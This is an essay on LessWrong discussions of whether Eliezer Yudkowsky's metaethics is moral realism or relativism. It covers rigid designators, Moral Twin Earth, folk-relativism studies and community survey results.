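Yudkowsky replied that "realism" can mean that moral statements answer a well-formed question and are true or false. It can also mean that morality is "transcendent ineffable stuff" that compels all agents to obey and could make murder right if its state were different. He accepted only the first view, which he preferred to call cognitivism.

He thought that only physical events and logical implications can make a statement true. On his view, "saving babies is right" follows from premises that belong to the subject of morality, much as theorems about whole numbers follow from the axioms of arithmetic. This also explained how morality could rest on a long list of premises and still be factual. We have good reason to prefer simpler hypotheses about what causes physical events, but no similar reason to think that simpler axioms are truer.

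One commenter questioned the comparison with mathematics. Someone trying to find out whether P equals NP (roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check) would try other axioms if the first set did not settle it, so the question must be about something beyond any particular set of axioms. The commenter thought that morality, as Yudkowsky described it, had nothing comparable outside us. Yudkowsky answered that axioms identify what we are talking about, so changing them would change the subject from the integers to something else rather than make 2 + 2 equal 5.

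This explains how a moral statement could be true without any ineffable stuff. But the commenter was right that morality differs from arithmetic, because separate objects such as pebbles give aliens a reason to arrive at our whole numbers, while nothing obvious would lead them to our moral premises.

Yudkowsky accepted that the Babyeaters had different premises, and concluded that they were not discussing morality. In his view, a translation program that renders their word as "morality" makes a mistake. With the translation corrected, neither species would dispute the other's claims about morality or about "babyeating". The aliens would go on eating babies, as Pebblesorters go on sorting pebbles.

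### Komponisto and the metre bar

Komponisto, who had wanted morality to arbitrate between humans and Pebblesorters, thought this view was what the general public calls "moral relativism". Komponisto said it was relativist because it refers to particular agents, namely humans. This invites a charge of chauvinism, since the Babyeaters prefer something different and one can ask why we should do what *we* prefer. Komponisto thought the correct answer was "because that's what we prefer", and suggested that people dislike that answer partly because it seems to let human cultures with different values run over one another.

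Yudkowsky agreed that a theory which refers to humans in this way would be relativist, but denied that his theory did so. He said we should save children because they should live, be happy and have fun. Humans find that reason compelling, but it does not mention humans. If human preferences helped to *make* saving children right, he would have to say that eating them would be right if we wanted to.

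Komponisto understood this, and granted that Yudkowsky used "right" as a rigid designator, a word that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who introduced the term, used the metre as an example. A metal bar in Paris once fixed the length that people called a metre. If the bar had been hotter, it would have been more than a metre long, but the length of a metre would have been the same. The bar determined which length "one metre" refers to, but the phrase does not mean "as long as that bar, whatever its length".

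In *No License To Be Human*, a post from August 2008, Yudkowsky had treated "right" in much the same way. As readers in the 2010 thread explained it, "right" refers to a particular computation that human brains happen to carry out, not to whatever computation they would carry out if they were different. A species therefore cannot, in general, find out what is right by consulting its own brains.

Suppose someone alters every human to love eating babies. The table shows whether "Eating babies is right" would then be true, depending on who says it and which situation they are describing.

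| Speaker | Describing the world as it is | Describing the world after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Humans as they are | false | false |
| Altered humans | true | true |

The answer stays the same along each row because what a rigid word refers to doesn't depend on the values of the people it is used to describe. The rows differ because the altered humans use the same word to refer to something else, so what they say is true and doesn't contradict our denial.

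Richard Chappell set out this structure a year later, after Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) asked readers to explain the view in *What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?* (2011). On Chappell's reading, "right" means, roughly, promoting certain external goods, such as people's happiness, and it has that meaning because the speaker desires those goods. The speaker's desires, or an idealised version of them, play the same role as the metal bar. If Chappell had the values of a killer, he would speak truly when he said "Murder is right!", but in a slightly different language.

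Chappell did not accept the theory he had clarified. He thought it only moved the usual problems of relativism elsewhere. If my word "right" refers to whatever my deepest values pick out, I can know without investigation that my deepest values are right. This kind of infallibility seemed implausible to him.

Komponisto called the summary excellent and replied that people can be mistaken about what their own deepest values are, which allows for a great deal of moral error. But Chappell also wanted to allow that someone who knew exactly what their deepest values were, and everything that followed from them, could still wonder whether those values were right. Yudkowsky's theory seems to leave no room for that doubt.

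Komponisto still thought that the theory would not satisfy people who worry about relativism. Komponisto believed that no theory could, because information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents such as humans, and nobody could extract the same information from a paperclip maximiser. Chappell answered that if morality cannot be objective enough, that is no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to Mackie's conclusion that ordinary moral judgments are all false.

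### Is the choice of standard chauvinist?

Only one of komponisto's two reasons for calling morality relative involves persuasion. In the 2010 thread, komponisto pointed out that nobody can convince Babyeaters or Pebblesorters to take an interest in rightness, and wrote that the lack of a "totally-neutral, agent-independent persuasion route" is what makes morality relative. This argument needs a linking premise close to (c), because it concerns what interests a mind, not what the mind believes. The premise is also too strong. No argument would make humans care about prime heaps as Pebblesorters do, but that doesn't make the question of whether 91 is prime relative.

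The other reason would remain even if every mind were easy to persuade. "Right" refers to one narrow computation among countless others. Komponisto asked what was so special about it, and answered that Yudkowsky had looked at human brains and decided to preserve what he found. Someone could say the same about the metre. A length in metres is a matter of fact, but people could have chosen a different bar as the standard, and a tailor who measures in yards is not making a mistake.

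Komponisto illustrated the point with a machine that works out what is right. Its program need not mention humans, but its programmers decided what to put in it by consulting something in their own heads. So, in komponisto's terms, Yudkowsky's "metamorality" depends on humans even though his morality does not.

Yudkowsky replied that he did not see how anyone could decide what *ought* to count as a moral justification without already having a moral view. People examine their own conclusions to discover premises they cannot directly observe, but they do not build a standard of justification from nothing. This seems right, and it rules out the idea that he should have chosen from a neutral position. But a Babyeater philosopher could say the same, so the symmetry that readers noticed in 2008 remains.

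Chauvinists normally give extra weight to their own group because it is their own. The human standard in the story doesn't favor humans in this way, since it protects young Babyeaters from adult Babyeaters. Doing what we prefer also doesn't have to mean overriding other cultures, because we may prefer to leave them alone. One commenter observed that our own moral reasoning might lead us to respect the aliens' values, and that we would then be foolish to expect them to respect ours in return.

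### Spaniards and abolitionists

In the most damaging reply in the thread, a commenter copied Yudkowsky's remark about translation and replaced the Babyeaters with Spaniards. In this version, morality is about protecting freedoms, and if we could overcome the translation problems, Spaniards would agree with us about what is moral and we would agree with them about what is "familydutyhonoring". The commenter called this absurd, since the right translation of *ética* is "ethics".

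In another version of the commenter's example, everyone speaks the same language. A defender of slavery says that morality is about the proper relationship between races, and that abolitionists are not wrong about morality because they are talking about "abolitionism". The commenter asked by what standard we should ever say "we mistranslated the word" instead of "we disagree".

Yudkowsky's standard for whether two people are talking about the same thing comes out most clearly in his answers to other people. One reader asked about a man who feels righteous when he murders a girl for having been raped, and another who feels righteous when he saves her. Suppose brain scans showed the same emotions in both. Yudkowsky said that whether they were talking about the same thing depended on whether the murderer would still disagree if he knew all the facts and understood his own mind completely. If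 he would, the two men would be talking about different things despite having the same feeling. Similarly, if one alien species saw green when it thought about real numbers, and another saw green when it thought about ordinals, the numbers that describe positions in an ordering, they would get nowhere by debating the properties of "what makes me see green".

By this standard, slaveholders and abolitionists were probably talking about the same thing, since false beliefs supported slavery and argument helped to end it. Slaveholders would also have objected to being enslaved. The Babyeaters, as Yudkowsky understood them, would not change their minds no matter what they learned. So the theory does not imply that people who disagree about morality are always talking about different things, and the commenter's parody fails in its simple form.

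But this makes disagreement depend, as it did for Sally and Bob, on where reflection would lead people. Yudkowsky admitted that humans who seem to disagree about morality may sometimes be talking about different things. As in 2008, he thought this was a drastic assumption, and he recommended a "sort of courtesy" of hearing each other out. Someone asked whether he could see why people get annoyed when he builds that courtesy into his terminology. The annoyance is understandable, because if no fact or argument would have moved a particular slaveholder, we would have to tell his victims that he and the abolitionists had never disagreed about morality, and they would find that strange.

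Translators usually rely on how people use a word. If the Babyeaters use a word to praise and blame one another, decide what to do and teach their surviving young, a translator has good reason to translate it as "good". The human and Babyeater standards also overlap. One commenter observed that both the humans and the Babyeaters in the story tolerate reasonable mistakes. Another pointed out that eating most of the young leaves enough food and parental care for the rest, which makes an affectionate society possible. The practice could therefore have begun as a terrible but recognisable sacrifice for the common good.

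A commenter who designed aliens for role-playing games offered a subtler case, the winged Zaee. They think it seriously wrong for a mother to keep raising her son once he is ready to fly. She must give him to a friend or exchange him for another child. The Zaee do not apply this rule to humans, whose children cannot fly. In other respects, the Zaee are much like us. The commenter asked whether they are interested in morality or in some other concept that happens to overlap with it.

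If "right" stands for one exact list of considerations, and the rule about flying would survive all reflection, then the Zaee are talking about a different subject from ours. That would be odd to say, since they share nearly all our views on murder, theft and kindness. Yudkowsky could say that the two subjects are similar enough for most purposes, but he would be admitting that sharing a subject is a matter of degree.

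Another commenter pointed out that "should" often has nothing to do with morality. When one murderer tells another, "We should dump the body in the river," he is giving advice, and it would be odd to accuse him of a factual error about ethics. A human might also tell a Babyeater, "We should sign a treaty banning antimatter weapons," and expect the alien to see why. Somebody suggested that "should" has a separate, rational sense in which both species should sign. This explains the examples, but only by letting context determine what "should" means, and a relativist thinks context also determines what it means in moral claims.

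### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers had been discussing a similar case since the early 1990s. It adapts a thought experiment by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam about a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a substance other than H₂O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to the other substance, so they do not contradict our chemists when they say "water is not H₂O".

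Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons applied this to ethics. They targeted naturalist moral realism, which *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes as the view that objective natural facts, independent of anyone's stance, make some moral claims true. A naturalist must explain how a word like "right" came to refer to a particular natural property. As Chappell notes in the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), the naturalist might say that "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. If we tend to praise acts that maximise happiness, then being right is maximising happiness.

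A society much like ours might praise people for keeping certain rules, even when breaking them would make everyone happier. If a man broke a promise and slightly increased the total happiness of the people involved, we would call this right and they would call it wrong. On the naturalist's account, both statements are true, because their "wrong" refers to breaking rules and our "right" refers to maximising happiness. Horgan and Timmons think the two societies obviously disagree. If so, the account is wrong about what moral words mean.

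The argument also threatens Yudkowsky's theory, although he thought that idealised values, rather than the causes of praise, determine what "right" refers to. Horgan and Timmons's complaint, like the one about Spaniards, is about meaning. They do not say that a moral truth must be able to persuade the other planet, so their argument does not depend on any linking premise. Someone could therefore reject every version of that premise and still think Yudkowsky's account of moral truth was wrong.

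Yudkowsky could reply, as he had about the Pebblesorters, that the two societies are in conflict without disagreeing, since they want the man to do different things. This conflict might be enough to explain why they seem to disagree. In 2013 Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuitions behind the thought experiment, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

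The intuition seems strongest when the twins resemble us, as Spaniards do. We picture each side offering reasons and half expect somebody to be persuaded. The intuition is weaker for Babyeaters who would never change their minds, and weaker still for Pebblesorters. Part of it may therefore come from the hope that an argument would succeed. If so, Yudkowsky could agree that the twins share a subject. But some philosophers have the intuition even when they stipulate that no argument would succeed.

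Chappell is one of them. He thought the concept of morality itself allows people who share it to disagree irresolvably about which acts are right. A commenter called orthonormal asked him why baby-eating aliens should have "veto powers" over human moral intuitions. Chappell answered that his view gives them none, because he can call it unreasonable to want babies eaten for its own sake. This answer combines both of Yudkowsky's claims with a genuine disagreement, since the aliens may be wrong even though no argument would persuade them. However, it again needs facts about what is reasonable that have no further explanation, which Yudkowsky had tried to avoid in his theory.

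### What do ordinary speakers think?

Both sides in the 2010 thread claimed to know what ordinary people mean. Komponisto thought belief in ineffable moral stuff was the "naive, common-sense human view". Yudkowsky said that common sense holds only that it is wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water-gourd, and that people start talking about ineffable stuff only after a lot of bad philosophy. A third commenter thought the public took relativism to mean that nobody can be mistaken about morality, and in that sense Yudkowsky was not a relativist.

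Psychologists had begun to study whether people believe in objective moral truth. *Folk Moral Relativism*, by Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, reviews the earlier results, which mostly suggested that they do. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, participants read that John says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it isn't. About 78% said one of them was right and the other wrong, rejecting the option that there was no fact of the matter. In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told people that another participant disagreed with their moral judgments, and 70% answered that the other person was surely mistaken.

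Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that these results depended on who was disagreeing. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, we assume that one of them is wrong, but an American and an Australian may both be right. The researchers asked 223 students at a New York college to consider a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and another who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. In each case, a classmate of the student thinks the act is wrong and somebody else thinks it is permissible. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of these two people must be wrong.

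When the other judge was a fellow student, the average rating was 5.4. It fell to 4.4 when the judge belonged to an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, and to 3.2 when the judge was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than two points in every group. Answers from 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern, but the effect was weaker. The kind of judge explained about 4% of the variation in their answers, compared with 16% in New York.

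The question is flawed because saying that someone "must be wrong" can sound like a moral accusation. Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers, responded to this worry in a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010), reporting that they had asked other participants whether one of the beliefs had to be "incorrect" and found the same key result. Another team has since replicated the original experiment, according to FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in a database of replications. *Children's developing metaethical judgments* reports a separate study of 136 children aged four, six and nine, in which only the nine-year-olds were more willing to say that both judges could be right when one came from another planet.

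Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) made a more serious criticism in *Folk Moral Objectivism*. They suspected that participants imagined the tribesman and the alien judging a different act. The description of the stabbing does not say whether the victim consented or was guilty of something, so a participant might suppose that the tribesman had a ritual in mind. Both judges could then be correct even if morality is objective. Sousa and colleagues repeated the study with questions about how the other judge understood the act, and the answers supported their suspicion. When they changed the design to fix this and other problems, most of the apparent relativism disappeared and rates of objectivism were high again.

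The original results would not have favoured komponisto over Yudkowsky anyway. If the Pentar's word for "permissible" means something about pentagons, the Pentar and the classmate can both be correct on Yudkowsky's theory, just as they can for a relativist. The revised results are more awkward for Yudkowsky. People who say that an alien is mistaken about a stabbing, even though it fully understands what happened, seem to think the alien is talking about the same thing we are. Horgan and Timmons rely on this intuition. But the results are weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because the participants read in English that the alien considered the act "permissible". The researchers had already translated the alien's word, and the 2010 dispute was about whether such translations are correct.

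Someone who says that the tribesman could be right may partly be trying to show respect for other cultures. Moss et al. (2025) found that people see relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, but less morally serious.

Sayre-McCord, in *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry*, gives a reason to doubt that better surveys would settle the matter. Suppose you wonder whether there is an all-powerful creator, and someone proves that most people use "God exists" to mean that there is love and mystery in the world. You would have to phrase your question differently, but you would be no closer to an answer. Similarly, someone who wonders whether torturing a child would be wrong whatever anybody thought of it will not learn the answer from a survey of how people use the word "wrong".

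Yudkowsky could not set the surveys aside so easily, because he claimed to mean the same thing by "right" as everyone else. If most people used the word as they use "winter", with a standard that shifts from one group to another, he could still define a fixed sense of it and say true things with it. But komponisto would then be correct that the public would call Yudkowsky's view relativism.

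## The 2013 thread: one view, several labels

In October 2013, Hallquist asked why readers had apparently not understood Yudkowsky's posts on metaethics. Even LessWrong's wiki said the posts had not explained his views very successfully. This puzzled Hallquist, who had found them perfectly clear. He wondered whether it had helped that he had already read the story about the Babyeaters and studied academic philosophy. Earlier comments had not shown him what people found difficult, although commenters had argued a lot about whether Yudkowsky counted as a relativist.

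In the 231 comments on the 2013 thread, readers classed Yudkowsky's view as relativism, subjectivism, realism, cognitivism and "subjective realism". Several of them agreed about what he had said but gave it different names.

### Two senses of "good"

The comment with the most votes, by Ishaan, said the confusion arose because Yudkowsky claimed both that morality is not arbitrary, so people can make definite statements about it, and that there are no universally compelling arguments. Ishaan thought these claims were compatible because Yudkowsky uses "good" to mean roughly what human beings would want after full reflection. Under that definition, a paperclip maximiser has no rival opinion about what is good, because it is pursuing something else. Ishaan called the quarrel "an entirely semantic confusion".

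In a later comment, Ishaan separated two senses of the word:

- **The human standard.** "Good" stands for what humans would agree on after reflection, and there is one correct account of it. Pebblesorters do not care about good or evil, only about heaps.
- **An agent's own morality.** "Good" stands for the part of an agent's preferences that concerns how everyone ought to act. Pebblesorters think that making correct heaps is good.

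An agent's own morality differs from its other tastes. Ishaan finds sugar yummy and doesn't mind if others disagree, but he could not be friends with someone who thought love was bad. Pebblesorters can make the same distinction. A good Pebblesorter tries to increase the total number of correct heaps, a selfish one hoards pebbles to build more heaps itself, and an evil one knowingly builds incorrect heaps.

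This ambiguity can make the two claims seem to clash even without a premise linking them. A reader who uses "good" for each agent's own morality may take the claim about persuasion to mean that different minds have different moralities, and Yudkowsky's denial of relativism to mean that they don't. But Yudkowsky was using the word for the human standard, and in that sense both claims can be true. If we use "good" for an agent's own morality throughout, his denial of relativism is false whether or not anyone can persuade a Pebblesorter, simply because that sense of the word varies from agent to agent.

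Ishaan compared the dispute to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, and considered such debates useless. That is too dismissive, because Yudkowsky claimed to mean the same by "good" as everyone else. About eight years later, a commenter called TAG complained that Ishaan's account made the theory an argument by definition, using a novel definition, even though Yudkowsky hates such arguments. The complaint is reasonable, but it is about whether the theory is justified, and a theory can be consistent even if nobody has given a good reason to accept its definitions.

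Tyrrell McAllister objected that the summary leaves out the rigid designator. He thought it should say that "good" stands for what humans *as they actually are* would want, because otherwise it implies that other things would be good if humans were different.

### Vanilla ice cream

Rob Bensinger, another contributor, asked how Yudkowsky's pair of claims differs from what anyone would say about ice cream. Bensinger prefers vanilla to chocolate. The preference isn't arbitrary, since it has physical causes and he can't change it at will. People can make definite statements about it, as they can about any other natural phenomenon, but no argument could make every possible mind like vanilla. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky saw ethics as most people see aesthetics, as a body of facts that people can study but that refer to the preferences of particular creatures.

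The example shows that a subject can contain truths even if no argument in it moves every mind. However, the truth here is that Bensinger prefers vanilla, and any competent reasoner could come to believe that by watching him order dessert. Arguments can't make that reasoner share his preference. So the example resembles the case of the paperclip maximiser that accepts a moral truth and does not care about it. It doesn't help with minds that reason well and reject the truth itself.

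It also misrepresents Yudkowsky's theory in one respect. If someone gave Bensinger a pill that made him prefer chocolate, it would no longer be true that he prefers vanilla. But Yudkowsky had used a similar example to argue that killing people would still not be right even if a pill made him want to do it.

A reader called buybuydandavis liked the comparison with taste but was unsure how far it went, and asked whether any argument would win over all humans, even if none would win over a paperclip maximiser. Bensinger answered that morality is like enjoying ice cream in general, which nearly every human does, rather than like preferring vanilla. He added that some arguments are compelling to all adolescents and adults of sound mind. This implies that Ruth and Daniel would eventually agree about retribution, but he offered no evidence for that prediction.

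### A word for cake

The reader gjm thought Yudkowsky's claim of objectivity rested entirely on definitions. Yudkowsky, gjm said, defines good and bad by what human beings in fact value, and then calls death and misery objectively bad. To many people, gjm wrote, this "sounds exactly like moral relativism plus terminological games".

In reply, nshepperd said that readers who think this are confusing a word's sense (roughly, what it means) with its reference (what it picks out). "The capital of France" and "the city with the Eiffel Tower" have different senses but refer to the same place. Suppose, nshepperd said, that humans value cake. If we define "good" as "whatever humans value", cake would stop being good if people lost their taste for it. If we define "good" as "cake", cake would be good whatever anyone valued. Yudkowsky's definition is of the second kind, with happiness, fun and so on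 in place of cake, so "good" and "human values" refer to the same things but are not synonyms.

gjm apologised, called the earlier comment "downright misleading" and endorsed this description of Yudkowsky's position. But a better description did not settle what to call it. Another participant, TheAncientGeek, objected that if what "good" refers to varies with the mind of the person saying it, that *is* relativism or subjectivism, and the distinction between sense and reference makes no difference. nshepperd answered that if relativism only says that people on different planets speak different languages, then of course it is true.

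Jack, who had argued for calling the view subjectivism, asked why anybody needs the extra concept. Since nobody can write down what "good" refers to, people have to keep consulting human values to find out. nshepperd replied that someone who valued cake would want a word for it, especially when choosing between plans that lead to cake and plans that don't. Jack could accept this as long as everyone understood that goodness, like cake, is something people created rather than discovered.

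Cake is a helpful example for both of them. As Jack says, people invented cake and decided what to call cake. But whether there is any cake in the cupboard does not depend on what anyone thinks.

### Subjectivism by another name

Jack said the view itself was less confusing than everyone's insistence on calling it realism. In Jack's description, an animal on Earth has partly ordered preferences about how the world should be and how similar animals should act. These preferences come from instinct and culture, and English-speaking members of the species describe them with words such as "right" and "wrong". Jack thought this was plainly subjectivism, and that people were playing word games to avoid admitting it.

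Hallquist replied that this was not Yudkowsky's view. English speakers determine what the word "water" means, but sentences about water are not about English speakers. In the same way, human values might determine what "right" refers to without being the subject of moral sentences.

This is a good reply, but Jack answered it well. Some mathematical function describes everything Hallquist finds funny, just as some function describes how atoms behave. If we can make morality objective by attaching the word "right" to a function, we can do the same for humour. Jack saw no reason to call morality objective unless we call every concept objective.

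Jack is right that the technique works for any subject, so it cannot show that morality is special. Defenders of Yudkowsky need to show that people already use "right" this way but don't use "funny" this way. How people talk is some evidence for this. Many of us would say a joke was no longer funny if everybody stopped laughing at it, but far fewer of us would say slavery was no longer wrong if everybody came to approve of it.

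An anonymous reader proposed a compromise. Humans might look like moral relativists from some universal frame of reference, the reader said, but no such frame exists, and from inside a human mind we experience morality as realists. The reader compared the brain to a stone tablet on which the rules are written. The reader suggested the name "subjective realist" for this view and denied that it was relativism, because relativists treat the choice of a morality as more or less arbitrary, while we have little control over the one that evolution and culture gave us.

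That is a poor reason to deny relativism. Nobody chooses a first language, but languages still vary from place to place, and a relativist can say the same about moralities. Jack answered that philosophers call the position moral subjectivism and usually define realism to exclude it.

Elsewhere in the thread, Jack pointed out that a subjectivist need not be a relativist. If morality depended on attitudes that all humans share, it would be subjective but universal. Jack thought Yudkowsky held something like this view, based on the attitudes people would have if they were perfectly rational and informed. But Jack also admitted to ending up "reading my view into it" when trying to describe Yudkowsky's position. Other readers may well have done the same.

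### A loud cognitivist

Douglas_Knight paid more attention to the labels Yudkowsky himself used. He wrote that Yudkowsky "loudly claims to be cognitivist" and "quietly equivocates on realism". Yudkowsky says he is a moral realist when asked, but he can also endorse the label of anti-realist cognitivist. He also loudly denies being a relativist, but so does practically everyone.

Jack found this baffling. An anti-realist who accepts cognitivism normally thinks either that all moral claims are false, as Mackie did, or that people's attitudes make some of them true. Yudkowsky rejected both descriptions. Jack wanted Douglas_Knight to use the definitions in standard reference works, which Jack said philosophers apply consistently.

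Douglas_Knight then found an inconsistency in one of those works, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its article on moral anti-realism reports that Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who wrote the encyclopedia's article on moral realism, counts subjectivism as a form of realism. Jack replied that philosophers recognize this as a minority usage. A reader who looks up both articles can still find two definitions of realism, one of which makes Jack's "subjectivist" a realist.

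Douglas_Knight thought the whole point of the 2008 posts was to stop using words like "realist" and "relativist", so anyone still arguing about those definitions after reading the posts had learned nothing from them. That seems harsh, since Yudkowsky himself kept insisting that he was not a relativist.

### Verdicts under each definition

The LessWrong post *Questions for Moral Realists* divides moral realism into three claims: that moral statements refer to something real, that there is only one true moral standard, and that this standard is rationally binding. Its writer accepts only the first. Alicorn, who replied, also accepts the second and bases the standard on the rights of persons, but she thinks prudence is rationally binding rather than morality. On her view, a perfectly prudent person who doesn't care about morality might have to act immorally. Yudkowsky also accepts the first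 two claims but not the third, although he describes the standard differently.

The table applies four definitions of realism to his theory.

| To be a realist, one must hold that... | Is Yudkowsky a realist? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| moral claims are true or false, and some are true (Sayre-McCord's two theses) | yes | he says both |
| moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes | disputed | killing would stay wrong whatever people came to want, but human values explain why "wrong" refers to what it does |
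| every competent reasoner would believe moral truths | yes, with a condition | a reasoner would first have to learn what "right" refers to |
| moral truths would motivate every competent reasoner | no | a paperclip maximiser can know what is right and not care |

Most of the disagreement comes from the condition about attitudes, which can mean two things. Hallquist's comparison with water supports counting Yudkowsky as a realist, since moral sentences are not about people's attitudes. Jack's example of humour supports the opposite answer, since attitudes are the only reason the word picks out one standard and not another. A reader called Vaniver gave an example that separates the two meanings. The Parthenon has 46 exterior columns, and 15 × 2 + 8 × 2 is also 46. Both are objective facts, but the architects could have used a different number of columns, while the sum could not have come out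 differently. On Yudkowsky's theory, the standard human beings ended up caring about could have been different, like the number of columns, but whether an act meets that standard is more like the sum.

A stricter condition about belief would count a view as realist only if aliens who reason well would discover the standard without meeting us. Yudkowsky's view would probably fail this condition, because nothing obvious would lead Pebblesorters to human morality.

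Two definitions of relativism also give opposite results.

| A relativist holds that... | Is Yudkowsky a relativist? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| the same moral claim can be true relative to one group's standard and false relative to another's | no | "right" already refers to one standard, so there is no group left to specify |
| the standard that "right" refers to depends on the values of whoever is speaking | yes | humans altered to love eating babies would use the word for a different standard |

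A LessWrong commenter in another discussion illustrated this with the word "blonde", which the commenter applies to different people than almost everyone else does, perhaps because of unusual colour perception. A relativist might say there is no objective fact about who is blonde, since the meaning varies from speaker to speaker. Yudkowsky would say that the word has one meaning in the commenter's language and another in the friends' language, and that in each language who is blonde is a matter of fact. The relativist and Yudkowsky are describing the same situation and disagree about how best to report it.

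In Hallquist's thread, komponisto made the dependence on the speaker explicit by writing Yudkowsky's theory as a formula. He had argued that morality for humans is what humans would want after reflection. But komponisto thought that he was implicitly relying on a general rule that he never defended, according to which, for any group X,

morality for X = what X would want after reflection

Anyone who puts Pebblesorters in place of X gets a Pebblesorter morality, and the theory then looks relativist. Yudkowsky would accept that Pebblesorters have a standard of their own but would refuse to call it morality. (Another commenter, TheOtherDave, doubted that he accepted even the human version, and thought he regarded what humans would want as only the best available approximation to morality.)

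Neither definition of relativism mentions persuasion. Someone can therefore call Yudkowsky a relativist without thinking that his claim about arguments undermines moral truth.

### "A decisive refutation"

TheAncientGeek reported that somebody had made that inference, presenting *No Universally Compelling Arguments* as a decisive refutation of moral realism in the belief that LessWrong's line was anti-realist. Yudkowsky, whose premise this person used, rejects that conclusion in the same series of posts.

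The inference depends on version (a) of the linking premise, which says that an objective truth must be able to persuade any mind. TheAncientGeek replied that no actual realist expects to persuade people who are irrational, insane or very unintelligent. Realists need only argue that "suitably motivated and equipped" people can discover moral truths independently, as they can with mathematics.

The qualification "suitably motivated" means that a paperclip maximiser that never looks into ethics because it has other goals does not count against the realist's claim, just as a mathematician's lack of interest in a theorem does not count against the theorem. But the realist must not make the qualification too demanding. If it requires caring about human beings, then only minds that already share much of our morality can test the claim.

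One reply to *Questions for Moral Realists* comes close to this mistake. It defines a compelling argument as one that can compel an agent who understands it and is committed to rationality as an end in itself. It argues that a paperclip maximiser uses reason only to serve its arbitrary aims, so its indifference has no bearing on realism. Another reader asked why the machine's aims are arbitrary and ours are not. The answer was that the machine has less interest in making its aims coherent, or in revising and improving them. That is true of some possible machines, but a maximiser could reflect as carefully as we do and find that its single aim was already coherent.

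### The same argument in 2019 and 2025

The assumption was still around six years later. In *Realism and Rationality*, bmgarfinkel (2019) discussed whether there are facts about what people should do, and a commenter, Viliam, brought up a superintelligent spider on Mars. Viliam understood moral realism as the claim that some sequence of clever words would convince the spider that reducing human suffering is good, and didn't believe such a sequence existed.

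bmgarfinkel had never heard of a moral realist who believed this. On bmgarfinkel's own definition, realism is true if there is anything that anyone should do, even if the only such fact is that the tallest man in the world should smile more. It does not matter whether he would be convinced, because the universe is billions of years old and not everyone is convinced of that either. bmgarfinkel agreed with Yudkowsky that no argument persuades every possible mind, and thought that most realists would agree too. Viliam answered that some people do seem to expect clever words to work on artificial intelligence, which will probably differ from us more than spiders do.

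TAG, who also took part in this discussion, used gravity to distinguish objective from universal. The gravitational constant, G, is the same everywhere, while the acceleration of a falling object, g, varies from planet to planet but does not depend on what anyone thinks. Viliam then described morality as "locally objective". That matches how many readers see Yudkowsky's theory, but not quite what Yudkowsky said, because he applied the standard of goodness to Pebblesorters too.

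In a comment on the 2019 post, ESRogs resisted the label "anti-realist" with another example from physics. Einstein showed that space and simultaneity are not what people had supposed, but it would be odd to call him a "space anti-realist". ESRogs thought people mean several related things by moral words, and many of these are matters of objective fact, although nothing matches every part of the ordinary idea. Someone with this view could be called a realist or an anti-realist, depending on how closely the facts have to match the ordinary idea.

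Readers were still disagreeing in 2025 or later, in an exchange where one had asked o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, to compare Yudkowsky's metaethics with another philosopher's. One participant considered it "deeply, deeply misleading" to call Yudkowsky a moral realist, because his theory was straightforwardly subjectivist and he used philosophical terms in his own way. This participant thought the theory might at most be a minimal form of realism. Another replied that it was straightforwardly realist, since it allows moral claims to be true and people to be mistaken about them, and added that Yudkowsky denies that moral belief is inherently motivating, but so do most realists. A third called the theory group-level relativism. A fourth had started reading the whole series to find out what Yudkowsky thinks about morality, had given up before the end, and still didn't know.

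They disagreed, as Jack and Hallquist had in 2013, about whether a view that makes moral truth depend on human values still counts as realism. None of them argued that moral claims cannot be true if some mind would remain unconvinced.

### What LessWrong readers believe

bmgarfinkel had written in 2019 that many members of the community identify as anti-realists. Bensinger replied with figures from the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, and bmgarfinkel conceded that the impression had probably been skewed. Conversations with friends and the tone of popular posts had been a poor guide.

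The 2016 survey included a question about which of five views people held. *2014 Survey Results* gives numbers for the same five views. The percentages below exclude people who chose none of them.

| View, as the 2016 survey described it | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Constructivism: a moral statement is true if an agent would accept it after rational deliberation | 40% | 40% |
| Subjectivism: some moral statements are true, but not universally, depending on the opinions of a person or culture | 27% | 28% |
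| Substantive realism: some are true because of moral properties that do not depend on minds | 17% | 18% |
| Non-cognitivism: moral statements are neither true nor false | 11% | 10% |
| Error theory: moral statements describe features that do not exist | 5% | 5% |

The answers barely changed, although the number of people choosing one of these views rose from 1,196 to 1,953. How many of them were realists depends on the definition of realism. By Sayre-McCord's two theses, everyone who chose constructivism, subjectivism or substantive realism is a realist, or 85% in 2016. If realism requires moral truth to be independent of all attitudes, only the 18% who chose substantive realism clearly qualify.

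This also makes it hard to compare readers with the professional philosophers in PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, most of whom favoured moral realism. The philosophers had to choose between "moral realism" and "moral anti-realism", and each could apply their own definition. The *Informal poll on moral realism among EAs at EAG Bay Area* covered about 50 people at a conference for effective altruists, a movement with close ties to LessWrong. The pollsters told anyone who did not know the term that moral realism means there are moral facts that hold regardless of anyone's beliefs or desires. About twice as many people rejected realism as accepted it. The pollsters might well have got a different result if they had explained Sayre-McCord's definition instead.

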